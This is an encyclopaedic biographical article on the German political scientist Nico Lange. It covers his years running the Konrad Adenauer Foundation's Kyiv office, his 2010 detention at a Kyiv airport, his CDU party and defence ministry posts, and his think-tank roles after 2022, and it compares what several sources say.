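# Nico Lange: career from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation to the German defence ministry and the Munich Security Conference

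## Foundation director in Kyiv, 2006–2012

Nico Lange, born in Berlin in 1975, is a German political scientist and a member of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Germany's main centre-right party. From 2006 to 2012 he ran the Kyiv office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), the political foundation close to the CDU. He then worked for the foundation in Berlin and Washington, joined the CDU's headquarters in 2018, and headed the leadership staff of the German defence ministry under Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer from 2019 to 2022. Since 2022 he has become a prominent commentator on Russia's war against Ukraine, for much of that time as a senior fellow of the Munich Security Conference. *Nico Lange*, a 2026 speaker page from the Austrian conference European Forum Alpbach, lists him as founder and director of an institute in Berlin.

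Lange studied political science at the University of Greifswald and did military service in Bosnia and Herzegovina and in Kosovo. He then taught international relations at the state university in St Petersburg on a scholarship from the Robert Bosch Foundation. *Nico Lange*, a biography published by the think tank GLOBSEC, dates the scholarship from 2003 to 2006, while other accounts date the start of his teaching to 2004.

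Lange arrived in Kyiv in December 2006, aged 31 and already fluent in Russian. According to a profile in the Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper, he then taught himself Ukrainian, mostly by listening to the radio, because he wanted to talk to politicians over coffee without a translator. He told the paper that European politicians text and call each other and settle matters informally, and that Ukrainians who wanted to succeed in Europe would have to do the same instead of holding stiff official meetings.

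### What a political foundation does abroad

Germany's political foundations are each close to one party but legally separate from it. They get most of their money from the state, provide political education at home and run offices abroad. The federal law on their funding, the *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* (2023), allows a party to recognise only one foundation, which must be independent of the party in law and in fact. No such law existed while Lange was in Kyiv. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2011), the Greens' counterpart to KAS, called for one and put federal funding for all the foundations at about 400 million euros a year. The encyclopaedia entry *Konrad Adenauer Foundation* gives KAS's 2009 budget as 120 million euros, 96.8 per cent of it public money.

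Critics question how separate the foundations are from the parties. DSi (2022), a research institute of the German taxpayers' association, wrote that the foundations owe their public funding to their independence, yet share people and structures with the parties. Lange's later move from KAS to the CDU's headquarters is an example of these ties.

The head of a foundation's office abroad therefore has an unusual job. Unlike a diplomat, Lange did not speak for a government and had no immunity from arrest, and offices like his fall under the law of the host country. KAS faced this problem again in Russia in 2013, when the authorities searched the offices of foreign organisations and opened, then dropped, a case against the foundation, according to the Berlin daily taz. A party official works to win elections, but a foundation's task is mainly political education, according to an expert statement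 for a Bundestag hearing. Lange published analyses as an independent scholar might, but he also had to brief politicians and look after delegations.

*A diplomatic scandal between Berlin and Kyiv*, a paper from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a state-funded research institute in Warsaw, says that in practice the Kyiv office supported German diplomacy, kept up a network of contacts in the Ukrainian elite and supplied German politicians, mainly from the CDU, with briefings and analyses. Its stated mission, according to the paper, was to support political, economic and social change and to provide political education. The CDU's leader, Angela Merkel, was chancellor throughout Lange's time in Kyiv, so although he could not make commitments on Germany's behalf, he had easy access to people who could.

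The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's record of the office's 2011 programme supports OSW's account. Much of the programme was ordinary educational work, such as seminars on how to deal with the Ukrainian past, a discussion of ethics with civil servants in Odessa and a study trip for young local councillors from several parties. Some of it was closer to party diplomacy. In February a delegation from UDAR, the new party of the boxer Vitali Klitschko, travelled to Berlin to make contact with the foundation and the CDU, and in October Klitschko met the premier of Thuringia. In April a senior KAS official from Berlin called on Yulia Tymoshenko, the former prime minister and by then leader of the opposition. The office also had some contact with the other camp, through a conference it held every year in Donetsk with "Young Regions", whose members came from the east and south, where President Viktor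 Yanukovych had his base.

The link with Klitschko went back at least to 2009. *The Boxer's Punch*, an article on German Foreign Policy, a website hostile to Berlin's foreign policy, described a 2009 health project run jointly with Klitschko's charity. Lange said the project's purpose was to change Ukrainian social values.

The Ukrainian foreign ministry objected to this kind of work. On 29 June 2010, three days after border guards had locked up Lange at the airport, it told foreign embassies that international foundations should keep to their statutory tasks and to Ukrainian law. Its spokesman, Oleh Voloshyn, told the Kyiv Post that a foundation may teach people how to build a party but should not give political advice or behave like a campaign strategist. This distinction is defensible, and a trip that puts a young party in touch with the CDU comes close to the line, but the ministry named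 nothing KAS had done to cross it. Most observers thought Lange had come to the authorities' notice because of something he had written.

### The report on Yanukovych's first 100 days

Yanukovych had lost the presidency in 2004, when the mass protests known as the Orange Revolution overturned a vote rigged in his favour. He won it in February 2010, beating Tymoshenko in a free election. Around Yanukovych's hundredth day in office, Lange published a KAS country report, *The first 100 Days after Change of Power in Ukraine*. He argued that a small group around the president and the new prime minister, Mykola Azarov, had taken control of the country within weeks.

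Two later studies can be used to check Lange's account. Susan Stewart, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, discussed many of the same topics in *Überraschungen in der Ukraine* ("Surprises in Ukraine"), published in October 2010. Kramer, Nurick and colleagues (2011) visited three Ukrainian cities for Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, and reported on the visit in *Sounding the Alarm*. They also heard the government's side.

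Lange began with the new majority in parliament. Under the existing rules only whole parliamentary groups could form a coalition, so Yanukovych's Party of Regions would have had to share power with one of the two large blocs from the Orange camp. A new law let individual deputies join. With the Communists, a smaller bloc and a number of defectors, the party no longer needed to compromise. Its majority had since grown from 226 to 238 of the 450 seats. The Constitutional Court approved the arrangement on 8 April, contradicting its own earlier ruling. Lange took that decision as a sign that courts, prosecutors and even universities were aligning themselves with the new rulers. Stewart agreed that the coalition broke the constitution, and reported allegations that some judges had voted under massive pressure. Kramer and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the method "arguably" went beyond the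 constitution, and that the defectors had allegedly taken bribes.

Lange's best evidence about parliament was that on 27 April, amid flying eggs and fistfights, deputies took only eight minutes to ratify a major treaty with Russia and pass the national budget, with no debate on either. The majority had also called off the local elections due in May, and Lange reported talk in Kyiv that they would take place in October under a changed electoral law that suited the Party of Regions. They did take place in October, on the 31st, under new rules that, as Stewart noted, banned electoral blocs, to the disadvantage of Tymoshenko's. Kramer and colleagues found strong evidence of manipulated returns in Kharkiv. By then the Constitutional Court had struck down the constitutional changes of 2004 and given back to the president the powers that parliament had gained from them, which went further than anything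 in Lange's report.

The section on opposition and media needs more qualification. Lange cited complaints of censorship by journalists at two national television channels, and wrote that the opposition now got very little airtime. Within months, two critical stations, TVi and Kanal 5, had lost broadcasting frequencies in a lawsuit. The winner belonged to the media group of Valery Khoroshkovsky, who also headed the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the country's domestic intelligence agency. Yet in 2011 Kramer and colleagues found opposition politicians, including Tymoshenko, speaking freely on live television. They wrote that the press increasingly censored itself, but without the written instructions it had received before 2004.

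Lange's clearest misjudgement concerned Tymoshenko. In May 2010 prosecutors reopened an old criminal case against her, and a deputy prime minister announced that members of the "so-called opposition" would soon be behind bars. In a report that June, which Ukrainian officials would treat as hostile, Lange judged the authorities too favourably. He thought a conviction "rather unlikely" and saw the case mainly as a signal to others. The Federal Foreign Office's *Minister of State Hoyer criticizes investigation against members of former Ukrainian government* (2011) recorded that the authorities forbade her to leave Kyiv in December 2010. They arrested her in August 2011, and that autumn a court sentenced her to seven years in prison. The verdict came in a different case, over the gas contract with Russia that she had negotiated as prime minister in 2009, but Lange's report would not have led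 a reader in Berlin to expect her imprisonment.

Yanukovych and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had signed the treaty in Kharkiv on 21 April, and parliament had approved it with little scrutiny. It allowed Russia's Black Sea Fleet to stay in Sevastopol, in Crimea, for 25 years beyond 2017, with an option of five more. In return, Ukraine got a discount of at least 30 per cent on Russian gas, up to 100 dollars per 1,000 cubic metres. Lange understood why the government had made the deal, since it was under severe pressure and the budget showed a deficit of 5.3 per cent even with the discount. But he objected to exchanging quick relief for long dependence. He also warned that a later government might feel obliged to question the deal because nobody had debated it.

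Stewart's evidence shows limits to the pull towards Moscow that hardly appeared in the June report. By October Yanukovych was resisting a Russian proposal to merge Ukraine's state gas company with Gazprom, and Ukrainian tycoons were getting protection from Russian buyers. The deal had also helped Ukraine with its Western lenders. Lange had called the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the West's most important means of influence and suspected that Kyiv would try to get IMF money without far-reaching reforms. The IMF accepted the budget, recognised some first reform measures and lent 15 billion dollars.

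The report closed with an appeal to the European Union and Germany to stop waiting and develop a strategy of their own. Lange did not specify that strategy in the report, but he explained his thinking over the next year, above all in an interview with Andrusieczko (2011), *From Within the Ukrainian Reality*. Ukraine and the EU were then negotiating an association agreement, a treaty on free trade and closer political ties. Many in Poland wanted the EU to sign it quickly to keep Ukraine on a European course, and the Ukrainian political scientist Vadim Karasiov argued that the EU would have more leverage after signing. Lange thought it would have less, because the draft contained no sanctions and the EU could only issue declarations once it had signed. He called the warning that Ukraine would otherwise fall to Russia "empty rhetoric", since few people in Kyiv wanted that. He also cited Bulgaria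 and Romania, where in his view the EU had made strategic decisions first and dealt with the problems afterwards.

Lange's position had a weakness, because pressure works only if the other side wants the reward soon enough. Stewart saw this more clearly. She wrote that Yanukovych thought in weeks and months and that an association agreement offered him nothing that soon, so she proposed small, quick benefits, such as an end to visa fees, each tied to a definite condition. The EU did hold back its signature at the Kyiv summit of December 2011, as Lange had advised, but Tymoshenko stayed in prison.

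### Ten hours at Boryspil airport

Lange landed at Kyiv's Boryspil airport on the afternoon of Saturday, 26 June 2010. Border guards told him that he could not enter Ukraine and would have to return to Germany. They put him in a room with people awaiting deportation. He said he could buy food and use the toilet but not leave, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Nico Lange, Director of Konrad Adenauer Foundation, held at Kyiv airport*. The guards said that they were acting on instructions from the SBU and gave no reason.

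Lange phoned the German embassy and his foundation. Judy Dempsey wrote in her New York Times column *Opportunity for EU sway in Ukraine* (2010) that he also called the chancellor's office, the foreign ministry in Berlin and several European lawmakers. The guards let him go after long talks between the two sides, at about half past midnight in one account and one o'clock in another. He told AFP, in a report carried by the Kyiv Post, that the official explanation was a misunderstanding. On the Monday the German government's spokesman said that Berlin was "irritated", according to another AFP report in the Kyiv Post. Tymoshenko apologised to him on behalf of the whole country in an interview that Ukraine-Nachrichten published in German as *Timoschenko fürchtet um das Image der Ukraine, wegen der Drohungen Lange abzuschieben* (2010).

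The explanation that it was a misunderstanding did not last long. On 30 June Anna Herman, deputy head of the president's administration, said that the SBU had had serious grounds. A member of parliament, Lesya Orobets, then asked the SBU for its reasons. Its acting head, Volodymyr Khimei, replied that it had banned Lange's entry under an article of the law on foreigners that covers national security and public order, but he refused to release the decision. KHPG's *SBU claims security considerations over Lange incident* quoted his letter in July. On 30 July the prosecutor general spoke of interference in Ukraine's internal affairs. None of the three officials said what Lange was supposed to have done, and according to KHPG's *Nico Lange never told why he was banned entry* (2010), he still did not know in late August.

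Khimei also stated in his signed letter, on behalf of the SBU, that the service had issued the ban. This settles who was responsible and agrees with what the guards told Lange on the spot. Kramer and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the detention "may not have been the work of the SBU", but gave no reason for the doubt.

Most observers thought the 100-days report was the cause. The timing suggested it, since the report and a similar interview with Deutsche Welle, Germany's foreign broadcaster, had come out only weeks earlier. The SBU's other activities that spring also suggested it. On 18 May an officer had brought the rector of a university in Lviv a letter about student protests to sign, and a week later another hinted to a Russian journalist in Kyiv that Ukraine might deport him. Coynash (2010), in *Creeping Soviet Rot*, held Khoroshkovsky personally responsible and remarked that after such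 a critical article, no explanation even seemed necessary. OSW called the connection possible but made clear that it was speculating.

*SBU Versus Western Analysts* (Kuzio 2010, with a co-author) went further and inferred that the SBU had a blacklist of Western experts, like the Soviet KGB, and that Ukraine now pursued a purely pro-Russian foreign policy. One airport detention is too little evidence for those conclusions. Lange had written in his report that Kyiv would probably turn to Europe next, and the continuing talks on the association agreement suggest that he was closer to the truth.

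The link to the report remains an inference, though a good one. The prosecutor general's phrase about interference could equally describe the foundation's work with political parties. On 25 June, the day before the detention, the office had finished a three-day tour of southern Ukraine on Christian Democratic values (*Dialogtour zu Christlich-Demokratischen Grundwerten*). Only the SBU's decision could show whether the report or the party work weighed more. In the first days Lange hoped that it was all "a huge misunderstanding", but by July he was telling Dempsey that the security services had perhaps wanted to make an example of him for other organisations.

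Some published details of the detention are wrong or doubtful. OSW dated it to 26 April, both in translation and in the Polish original, *Dyplomatyczny skandal na linii Berlin–Kijów* (2010). This must be a mistake, because OSW published the piece on 30 June and described the German reaction of that same week, and AFP and the Kyiv Post both place the event in June. Dempsey wrote that Lange "had already been detained in April", but no report from that spring mentions such an incident, and neither does the Kyiv Post's later profile of him. OSW's mistaken date most likely gave rise to the claim of a second detention. Accounts also differ on how long Lange was held. The Local's *Ukraine detains top German political observer*, based on a German agency report, gives eight hours, while Lange and most others said about ten, which fits an afternoon landing and a release after midnight.

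The most serious discrepancy is a claim in some online biographies that the SBU arrested Lange on suspicion of espionage. The reports from 2010 do not support it. Neither Herman, Khimei nor the prosecutor general is on record as using the word "espionage", and the provision Khimei cited is a ground for refusing a foreigner entry at the border, which does not imply a criminal charge.

Lange stayed in his post and remained critical. In October 2011 he told Andrusieczko that SBU agents were turning up at the foundation's training sessions on European integration for journalists. By then, other assessments of Ukraine had moved closer to his. Freedom House had downgraded the country from "free" to "partly free" in January, and The Moscow Times' *U.S. Slams Russia on Rights* (2011) reported that the US State Department had found that human rights there had deteriorated after years of improvement.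 Around the turn of the year, his office was preparing to train election officials and send observers for the October 2012 parliamentary election. He moved to the foundation's Berlin headquarters in 2012.

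## Party strategist and head of the defence ministry's leadership staff, 2012–2022

In Berlin, Lange led the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's domestic policy team until 2017. His GLOBSEC biography also lists him as deputy director for political consulting. He gave politicians analysis and advice, as he had in Kyiv, but now about Germany instead of Ukraine. In 2014 he chaired a task force on the future of political parties.

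The question mattered to the CDU in practice because it was struggling to attract and keep members. Peter Tauber, then its secretary general, the elected politician who runs the party's organisation and campaigns on behalf of its chair, appointed Lange to a commission on party reform. A party congress adopted the resulting resolution, *Meine CDU 2017* ("My CDU 2017"), in December 2015. In it the CDU reported that about 14,000 people joined each year but too many soon left. Party boards at every level now had to include an officer responsible for members, and district boards had four weeks instead of eight to decide on an application. From 2017 any group of 500 members could put a motion to the federal congress, and the party wanted women to make up more than 30 per cent of its members by 2020. Schoofs, in *„Meine CDU 2017“*, describes the reform as an attempt to secure the CDU's future as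 a mass-membership party. Because a commission worked on these proposals, they reveal little about Lange's own ideas.

As a member of the commission, Lange advised the party on its internal affairs while the foundation employed him. In 2016, after the CDU had lost the state election in Baden-Württemberg, he also toured local branches there with Thomas Strobl, one of the party's deputy leaders. This is a clearer case of overlap between foundation and party than his later move to headquarters, because he filled both roles at once. However, foundation employees may belong to a party and work for it in their own time.

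In 2017 Lange went to Washington to run the foundation's United States office, a post similar to his earlier one in Kyiv. By April 2018 he had changed jobs twice more, and both moves brought him closer to Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer.

### From Saarland to party headquarters

Kramp-Karrenbauer was premier of Saarland, a small state on the French border. Its government made Lange its commissioner for innovation and strategy. His biography at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, places this post between his jobs in Washington and at CDU headquarters, as other biographies do, but gives no dates. Lange was still in Washington at the start of 2018 and joined party headquarters that April, so he cannot have spent much more than three months in Saarland.

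He can have worked for Kramp-Karrenbauer as premier for only about two of them. On 19 February Merkel presented her as the CDU's next secretary general, and Kramp-Karrenbauer announced that she would give up the premiership, according to DW's *Merkel taps potential successor for key party job* (2018). The party congress voted on 26 February. That same week Saarland's parliament elected Tobias Hans to succeed her as premier, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported. A commissioner for innovation could hardly have achieved much in that time. The post matters mostly because it is the earliest known link between Lange and the politician he worked for until the end of 2021.

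When Lange arrived at CDU headquarters in April 2018, Kramp-Karrenbauer had been secretary general for about six weeks and Merkel still led the party. Some accounts of his career wrongly say that Kramp-Karrenbauer was already the newly elected chairwoman. Merkel did not announce that she would give up the leadership until October, after a run of bad elections. In December, 1,001 delegates met in Hamburg and chose Kramp-Karrenbauer over the corporate lawyer Friedrich Merz by a very narrow margin. GPPi's *What Merkel’s Successor Will Mean for German Politics* (2018), written a week later at a Berlin think tank, still introduces her as the secretary general.

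The mistake matters because it obscures the role of party headquarters in 2018. OSW (2018) argued in February of that year that Merkel had in effect chosen her successor, and that the post of secretary general would soon become more important because the CDU was starting work on a new basic programme. Whoever coordinated that work could win over the regional activists whose support a future party leader would need. The new secretary general could also criticise the government without seeming disloyal, since she did not belong to it.

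From April to September 2018, Kramp-Karrenbauer went on a "listening tour" of the party. Thousands of members took part, according to the CDU (2018), and party headquarters turned their concerns into a list of questions for the new programme. When Merkel announced her departure in October, Kramp-Karrenbauer had just spent half a year meeting the people whose support she needed.

Lange arrived in the month the tour began, as deputy general manager of the party and director for policy planning and international policy. A general manager is a salaried official who runs the headquarters under the secretary general. The CDU's *Bericht der Bundesgeschäftsstelle* (2019), the headquarters' annual report, says that staff prepared the party congress and the programme for the European election, supported campaigns in the states, ran the party's media, trained its local organisers and assisted the expert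 committees that drafted policy. Lange's second title suggests that he worked more on policy than on organisation, but the whole headquarters worked on the tour and the programme, and it is hard to say how much he contributed to them.

Her time as party leader went badly. The CDU did poorly in the European election of May 2019, and she was strongly criticised for it. Some of that criticism could fairly extend to Lange, who was responsible for policy planning at headquarters, but it was aimed at her. In the foreword to the 2019 report, her successor as secretary general, Paul Ziemiak, and the general manager, Stefan Hennewig, responded that renewing the CDU would be neither easy nor quick. They pointed to a new communications plan and a study of the party's organisation that had shown where its local structures needed work.

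### What the leadership staff does

On 16 July 2019 the European Parliament elected the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Kramp-Karrenbauer took over the ministry the next day, which surprised some observers, as AFP's *Merkel's favoured successor to become German defence minister* (2019) reported. She remained party leader. Lange followed her to the ministry as head of the leadership staff (*Leitungsstab*), which works directly for the minister.

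According to a defence ministry brochure from December 2015, the leadership staff organised the minister's daily work. It made sure that information reached her and quickly passed her decisions to the offices concerned. It also coordinated dealings with the Bundestag's defence committee, handled questions from members of parliament, and prepared the minister's trips and official visits. It consisted of the minister's office, her military adjutants, the protocol section and a section for parliament and cabinet.

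The brochure dates from almost four years before Lange took the post, and a new minister can use such a unit differently. But the Bundesministerium der Verteidigung's current organisation chart, *Organisationsplan BMVg* (2026), shows the same four sections beside the minister and adds a personal assistant, so the brochure's description probably holds for the years in between.

Lange thus sat very close to the top of a ministry with about 2,000 posts, but outside its chain of authority. The differences are easiest to see from the people around him:

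| Post | Main task | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the leadership staff | Organises the minister's work, information and contact with parliament | Runs the minister's own staff and passes on her decisions |
| Permanent state secretary | Manages a share of the ministry for the minister | Directs whole departments, such as budget, law or personnel |
| Inspector general | Leads the armed forces and advises the government on military matters | Superior of all soldiers |
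| Spokesperson | Informs the media and the public | Runs a separate press staff |

The ministry's parliamentary state secretaries support the minister in the Bundestag, in cabinet and in public. Under Article 65a of the constitution, the minister alone commands the armed forces in peacetime, and command passes to the chancellor if Germany is attacked. In 2015 the head of the leadership staff held a lower civil-service grade than the head of the policy department.

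English biographies translate Lange's title as "chief of staff". He was a civilian who commanded no troops, and his job was closer to that of the White House chief of staff, on the smaller scale of one ministry. The translation can mislead because the US Army's chief of staff is its highest-ranking officer, and Britain's chief of the defence staff is the professional head of the armed forces. The German equivalent is the inspector general, who in Lange's time was General Eberhard Zorn.

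Such a post can still carry considerable influence, because the person who manages the flow of paper to a minister can affect what she sees, when she sees it and who speaks to her before she decides. How much influence depends on her trust, and Kramp-Karrenbauer already knew Lange from the party. He also understood her other office, as CDU leader. She often had to act as both leader and minister, for example when she met the CDU's committee on foreign and defence policy in September 2019. She announced her resignation as party leader in February 2020, having "failed to fill Angela Merkel's shoes" (Centre for European Reform, 2021), which meant Lange was now serving a minister who was no longer going to be chancellor.

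### Armed drones and the end in Afghanistan

It is much harder to show what Lange did with this position, because the advice a minister gets from her own staff usually stays private. Kramp-Karrenbauer made the decisions on the ministry's May 2021 plan for the future of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and in the two best-known controversies of her term, but there is no good evidence of what Lange advised in any of these cases.

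Germany had argued since 2014 about whether the Bundeswehr should have armed drones, long before either of them reached the ministry. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the CDU, its Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats (SPD) decided that the Bundestag would vote on arming the drones only after a thorough examination of the legal and ethical questions. In July 2020 the ministry sent parliament a report meant to meet that condition (Bundesministerium der Verteidigung, 2020). The ministry assured members that a military superior would decide on every use of weapons, normally in several steps, and could break off an attack at any time. Trained crews would operate the drones, usually from a base near the mission area.

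Germany was leasing five Heron TP drones from Israel, and Kramp-Karrenbauer wanted to arm them to protect soldiers abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, put the number of soldiers abroad at almost 3,200, many in Afghanistan and Mali. The SPD blocked the plan shortly before Christmas 2020. "We are negligently putting soldiers' lives at risk," the minister said.

Rolf Mützenich, the SPD's parliamentary leader, wanted a broader debate on what he called "automated killing". According to SpaceWar's *German government at odds over armed drones*, an AFP report, he said that half of Germans opposed it and complained that hardly anyone but the military had been heard, and never doctors or the churches. André Wüstner, head of the soldiers' union, replied that the country had spent years discussing five drones. The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned in protest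 at his party's decision.

Mützenich had a point about who had taken part in the debate, but "automated" was the wrong word for this plan. Under the rules in the ministry's report, a person would make each decision to fire, so these drones were not autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. One supporter of the plan said that a fighter pilot also presses a button and fires at a target many kilometres away that he cannot see. Requiring a person to make the decision did not settle whether crews who face no danger themselves would use force more readily.

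Lange was very probably involved in the matter, since his staff coordinated the ministry's dealings with the defence committee. It is unknown whether he shaped the minister's position, urged her to compromise or only arranged the meetings. The failure was in any case political, because no minister could arm the drones against the coalition partner's will.

After the United States decided to withdraw from Afghanistan without conditions, the last German soldiers left in haste at the end of June 2021, according to the political monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2024). The Taliban took Kabul in August, and the Bundeswehr had to go back to fly people out. The Bundestag later set up a committee of inquiry into the period from the American agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 to the evacuation.

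The committee delivered its report in February 2025. According to an account published by the Otto Brenner Preis, a German journalism prize, the report runs to more than 1,400 pages and criticises the government for a poor response to the crisis and uncoordinated assessments of the situation. This criticism concerns the government as a whole, and several ministries were involved in Afghanistan, so it cannot simply be applied to the defence ministry, let alone to the head of its leadership staff.

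The witness list gives some idea of where the committee looked for responsibility. In September 2024 it questioned General Zorn and Kramp-Karrenbauer's two permanent state secretaries, Gerd Hoofe and Benedikt Zimmer (Bundestag, 2024). The three had directed the armed forces and the departments. Kramp-Karrenbauer gave evidence on 14 November. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 93. Sitzung* (2024) also lists Stefan Rößel, who had headed the foreign minister's office, as a witness that day. His job was comparable to part of Lange's, and the committee evidently thought someone so close to a minister might have relevant knowledge. This is a reason not to dismiss Lange's post as mere administration, but it does not show what he did in the summer of 2021.

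Kramp-Karrenbauer left office in December 2021, when Olaf Scholz's government replaced Merkel's, but Lange's biographies date his time as chief of staff from 2019 to 2022 without explaining the difference. He may have stayed for a few weeks to hand over to his successor, or 2022 may mark the formal end of his employment. The dates do not establish that he was running the minister's staff when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By then Christine Lambrecht of the SPD was minister, and she and Scholz made the decisions that followed.

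## Conference fellow, adviser and institute founder since 2022

Since leaving the defence ministry, Lange has held no government office. His influence has depended on his expertise, his contacts and the reputation of the institutions he works with. The best known of these is the Munich Security Conference (MSC), where he became a senior fellow. The European Forum Alpbach listed him under that title in 2023, and he still used it in September 2025.

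The MSC is a foundation best known for its meeting of politicians, officials and military leaders in Munich every February. The 2026 meeting was the 62nd, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Die Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2026). The foundation also publishes reports and runs programmes during the rest of the year. It makes no decisions for governments, so a post there gives access to decision-makers but no authority over them.

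Some think tanks give the title "senior fellow" to full-time researchers, others to outside experts who contribute occasionally and may be unpaid. Whether the MSC paid Lange, and for how many hours, is not public. His fellowship was probably not full-time in its later years, since by January 2025 he also had posts at a Washington think tank and a consultancy.

A fellow does not normally speak for the Munich Security Conference (MSC). In 2023 its chairman, Christoph Heusgen, who had been Merkel's foreign policy adviser, did that. In a special issue that the German foreign policy magazine Internationale Politik (2023) produced with the MSC, Heusgen set out the aims of the conference's main public programme, while Lange contributed an essay under his own name about Germany's lack of preparation for the next changes in warfare. It makes sense to read his other articles and interviews as his own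 opinions too.

### The Zeitenwende initiative

The Atlantic Council gives Lange's full title as "Senior Fellow, Zeitenwende-Initiative". Chancellor Scholz used the word *Zeitenwende*, or "turning point", on 27 February 2022 to describe the change in German security policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The MSC had already used it in an autumn 2020 report, *Zeitenwende – Wendezeiten*, which it hoped would revive the German debate on foreign policy.

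The initiative held a series of public events called "Zeitenwende on tour", which began in Neuss and Bonn on 23 September 2022 and was supposed to reach all sixteen German states. By mid-July 2023 the MSC had scheduled events in fifteen towns, among them Hamburg, Leipzig, Cottbus and Furth im Wald, a small Bavarian town on the Czech border. The events in Flensburg and Berlin were still to come.

The main events were evening discussions where up to 250 people could question a panel of four to six politicians, academics, journalists and members of non-governmental organisations. The organisers also visited schools and held workshops and background talks with soldiers, police officers, journalists and people working in the arts. According to Heusgen, the livestreams, podcast and other online formats regularly reached more than 1,000 people.

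Heusgen wanted to correct the impression that security policy was a matter for elites in distant conference rooms. He argued that opinion polls were a poor substitute for conversation, because debate makes no progress if politicians follow polls on each detailed decision and the polls in turn depend on the latest decisions. He cited the debate about armed drones, which Kramp-Karrenbauer had lost while Lange was running her staff, as one that had lasted far too long. At the events, he wrote, people asked less about the range of particular weapons than about dependence on China, supply chains and how Germany should treat governments hostile to democracy.

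This is the organiser's own account, and the audiences were probably not typical of the country. They had chosen to spend an evening discussing security policy, and Heusgen described them as well informed and interested. The numbers were also small, since the seventeen halls would have held only about 4,250 people in total if full.

In the same issue, Stefan Mair, director of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, set a harder goal for the tour, writing that it should take people's objections seriously and carry them into the political process in Berlin. Heusgen reported that panellists often took up the audience's subjects in later conversations, but he named no policy that had changed as a result.

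Lange's title connects him with the initiative, which published his essay. It is unclear how many of the events he spoke at or whether he helped plan them. The programme suited someone who had spent much of his career in political education.

### Think tanks and universities

Lange's second fellowship is at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank that describes him as a nonresident senior fellow in its Transatlantic Defense and Security Program. Nonresident fellows do not work from a think tank's offices and usually have other jobs. CEPA lists his research topics as Russia's war against Ukraine, new technologies in security and defence, and cyber security. He has also been a senior adviser to GLOBSEC, an organisation that started in Bratislava and holds a large annual security conference. GLOBSEC does not explain what he did there or when he began.

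Lange has also taught at the Hertie School, a private graduate school of public policy in Berlin, and teaches at the University of Potsdam's Chair of Military History. In German universities, a "chair" is a professor's department, including its lecturers. Lange does not hold the chair, and the title of professor does not appear in any of his biographies. For an event at the University of Zurich in September 2025, the lecture organiser SIAF wrote that he was researching military strategy and technology on the battlefield in Ukraine.

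His biographies rarely give start or end dates for his posts. The dates below show only when he is known to have held each one, and he may have started earlier or stayed longer. Besides the posts already described, the table includes Rasmussen Global, a consultancy, and IRIS, the institute he founded in Berlin.

| Institution | Lange's role | Listed by | Still listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Security Conference | Senior fellow | 2023 | September 2025 |
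| University of Potsdam and Hertie School | Teacher | 2023 | September 2025 |
| CEPA | Nonresident senior fellow | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Rasmussen Global | Senior adviser | January 2025 | 2026 |
| GLOBSEC | Senior adviser | Undated | Undated |
| IRIS | Founder and director | 2026 | 2026 |

Most of these posts are common among former officials who comment on security policy. They give Lange readers, students and contacts on both sides of the Atlantic. Unlike the others, Rasmussen Global is a business.

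### Advising at Rasmussen Global

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former Danish prime minister, set up the firm on 1 October 2014, the day after he stepped down as secretary general of NATO. It advises clients on subjects such as international security, the European Union and emerging markets, according to *Anders Fogh Rasmussen*, a biography from the Ukrainian conference organisation Yalta European Strategy.

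The firm's ties to Ukraine's leadership go back to 2016, when Rasmussen became an adviser to President Petro Poroshenko. In June 2022 Poroshenko's successor, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Rasmussen to lead a working group on security guarantees for Ukraine with Andriy Yermak, then head of the president's office. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Rasmussen Global*, this led to the Kyiv Security Compact, a proposal for such guarantees. The firm's chief executive, Fabrice Pothier, and other staff also joined Ukrainian officials at a meeting of an international task force of former officials and generals, according to the office of the President of Ukraine. Pothier also advises Zelensky, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Fabrice Pothier (Moderator)*.

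The firm also helps companies do business in Ukraine. Rasmussen Global's *Ukraine Advisory* advertised an office in Kyiv and offered to connect clients with "the people who make decisions". The firm said it had helped one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms build relationships in Kyiv, secured investments in renewable energy and supported the delivery of high-tech drones to Ukrainian forces.

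Lange's role at Rasmussen Global is less clear. GLOBSEC calls him "a Senior Advisor at Rasmussen Global consulting the office of the President of Ukraine". This could mean that he advises the president's office himself, or that he contributes to the firm's work for it. His other biographies give only the title. The firm has given the same title to other former officials, including Tomáš Kopečný, the Czech government's envoy for the reconstruction of Ukraine and a former deputy defence minister. The title alone does not show how much work these advisers do or what they earn.

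Lange had joined by January 2025, when the Delphi Economic Forum, a Greek conference, listed the post. He does not appear to have explained the work publicly. If he does advise the president's office, his relationship with it has changed completely since his detention in 2010.

### What audiences learn about his interests

Broadcasters have usually introduced Lange by his most recognisable titles. In two discussions, DW mentioned only the MSC and his former job at the defence ministry. Those programmes may predate his work for Rasmussen Global, so they are weak evidence that anyone omitted it.

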